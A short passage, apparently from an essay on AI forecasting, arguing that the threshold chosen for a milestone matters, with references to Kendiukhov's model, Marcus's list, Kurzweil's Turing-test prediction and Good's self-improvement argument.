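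The choice of threshold hardly affected the date in Kendiukhov's model, but it also matters for real milestones, which can be years apart. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize, before it could do most of the things on Marcus's list, and most of the economy did not change. If a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil's forecast will be correct even if that computer can't design a better one, the ability Good's argument depends on.
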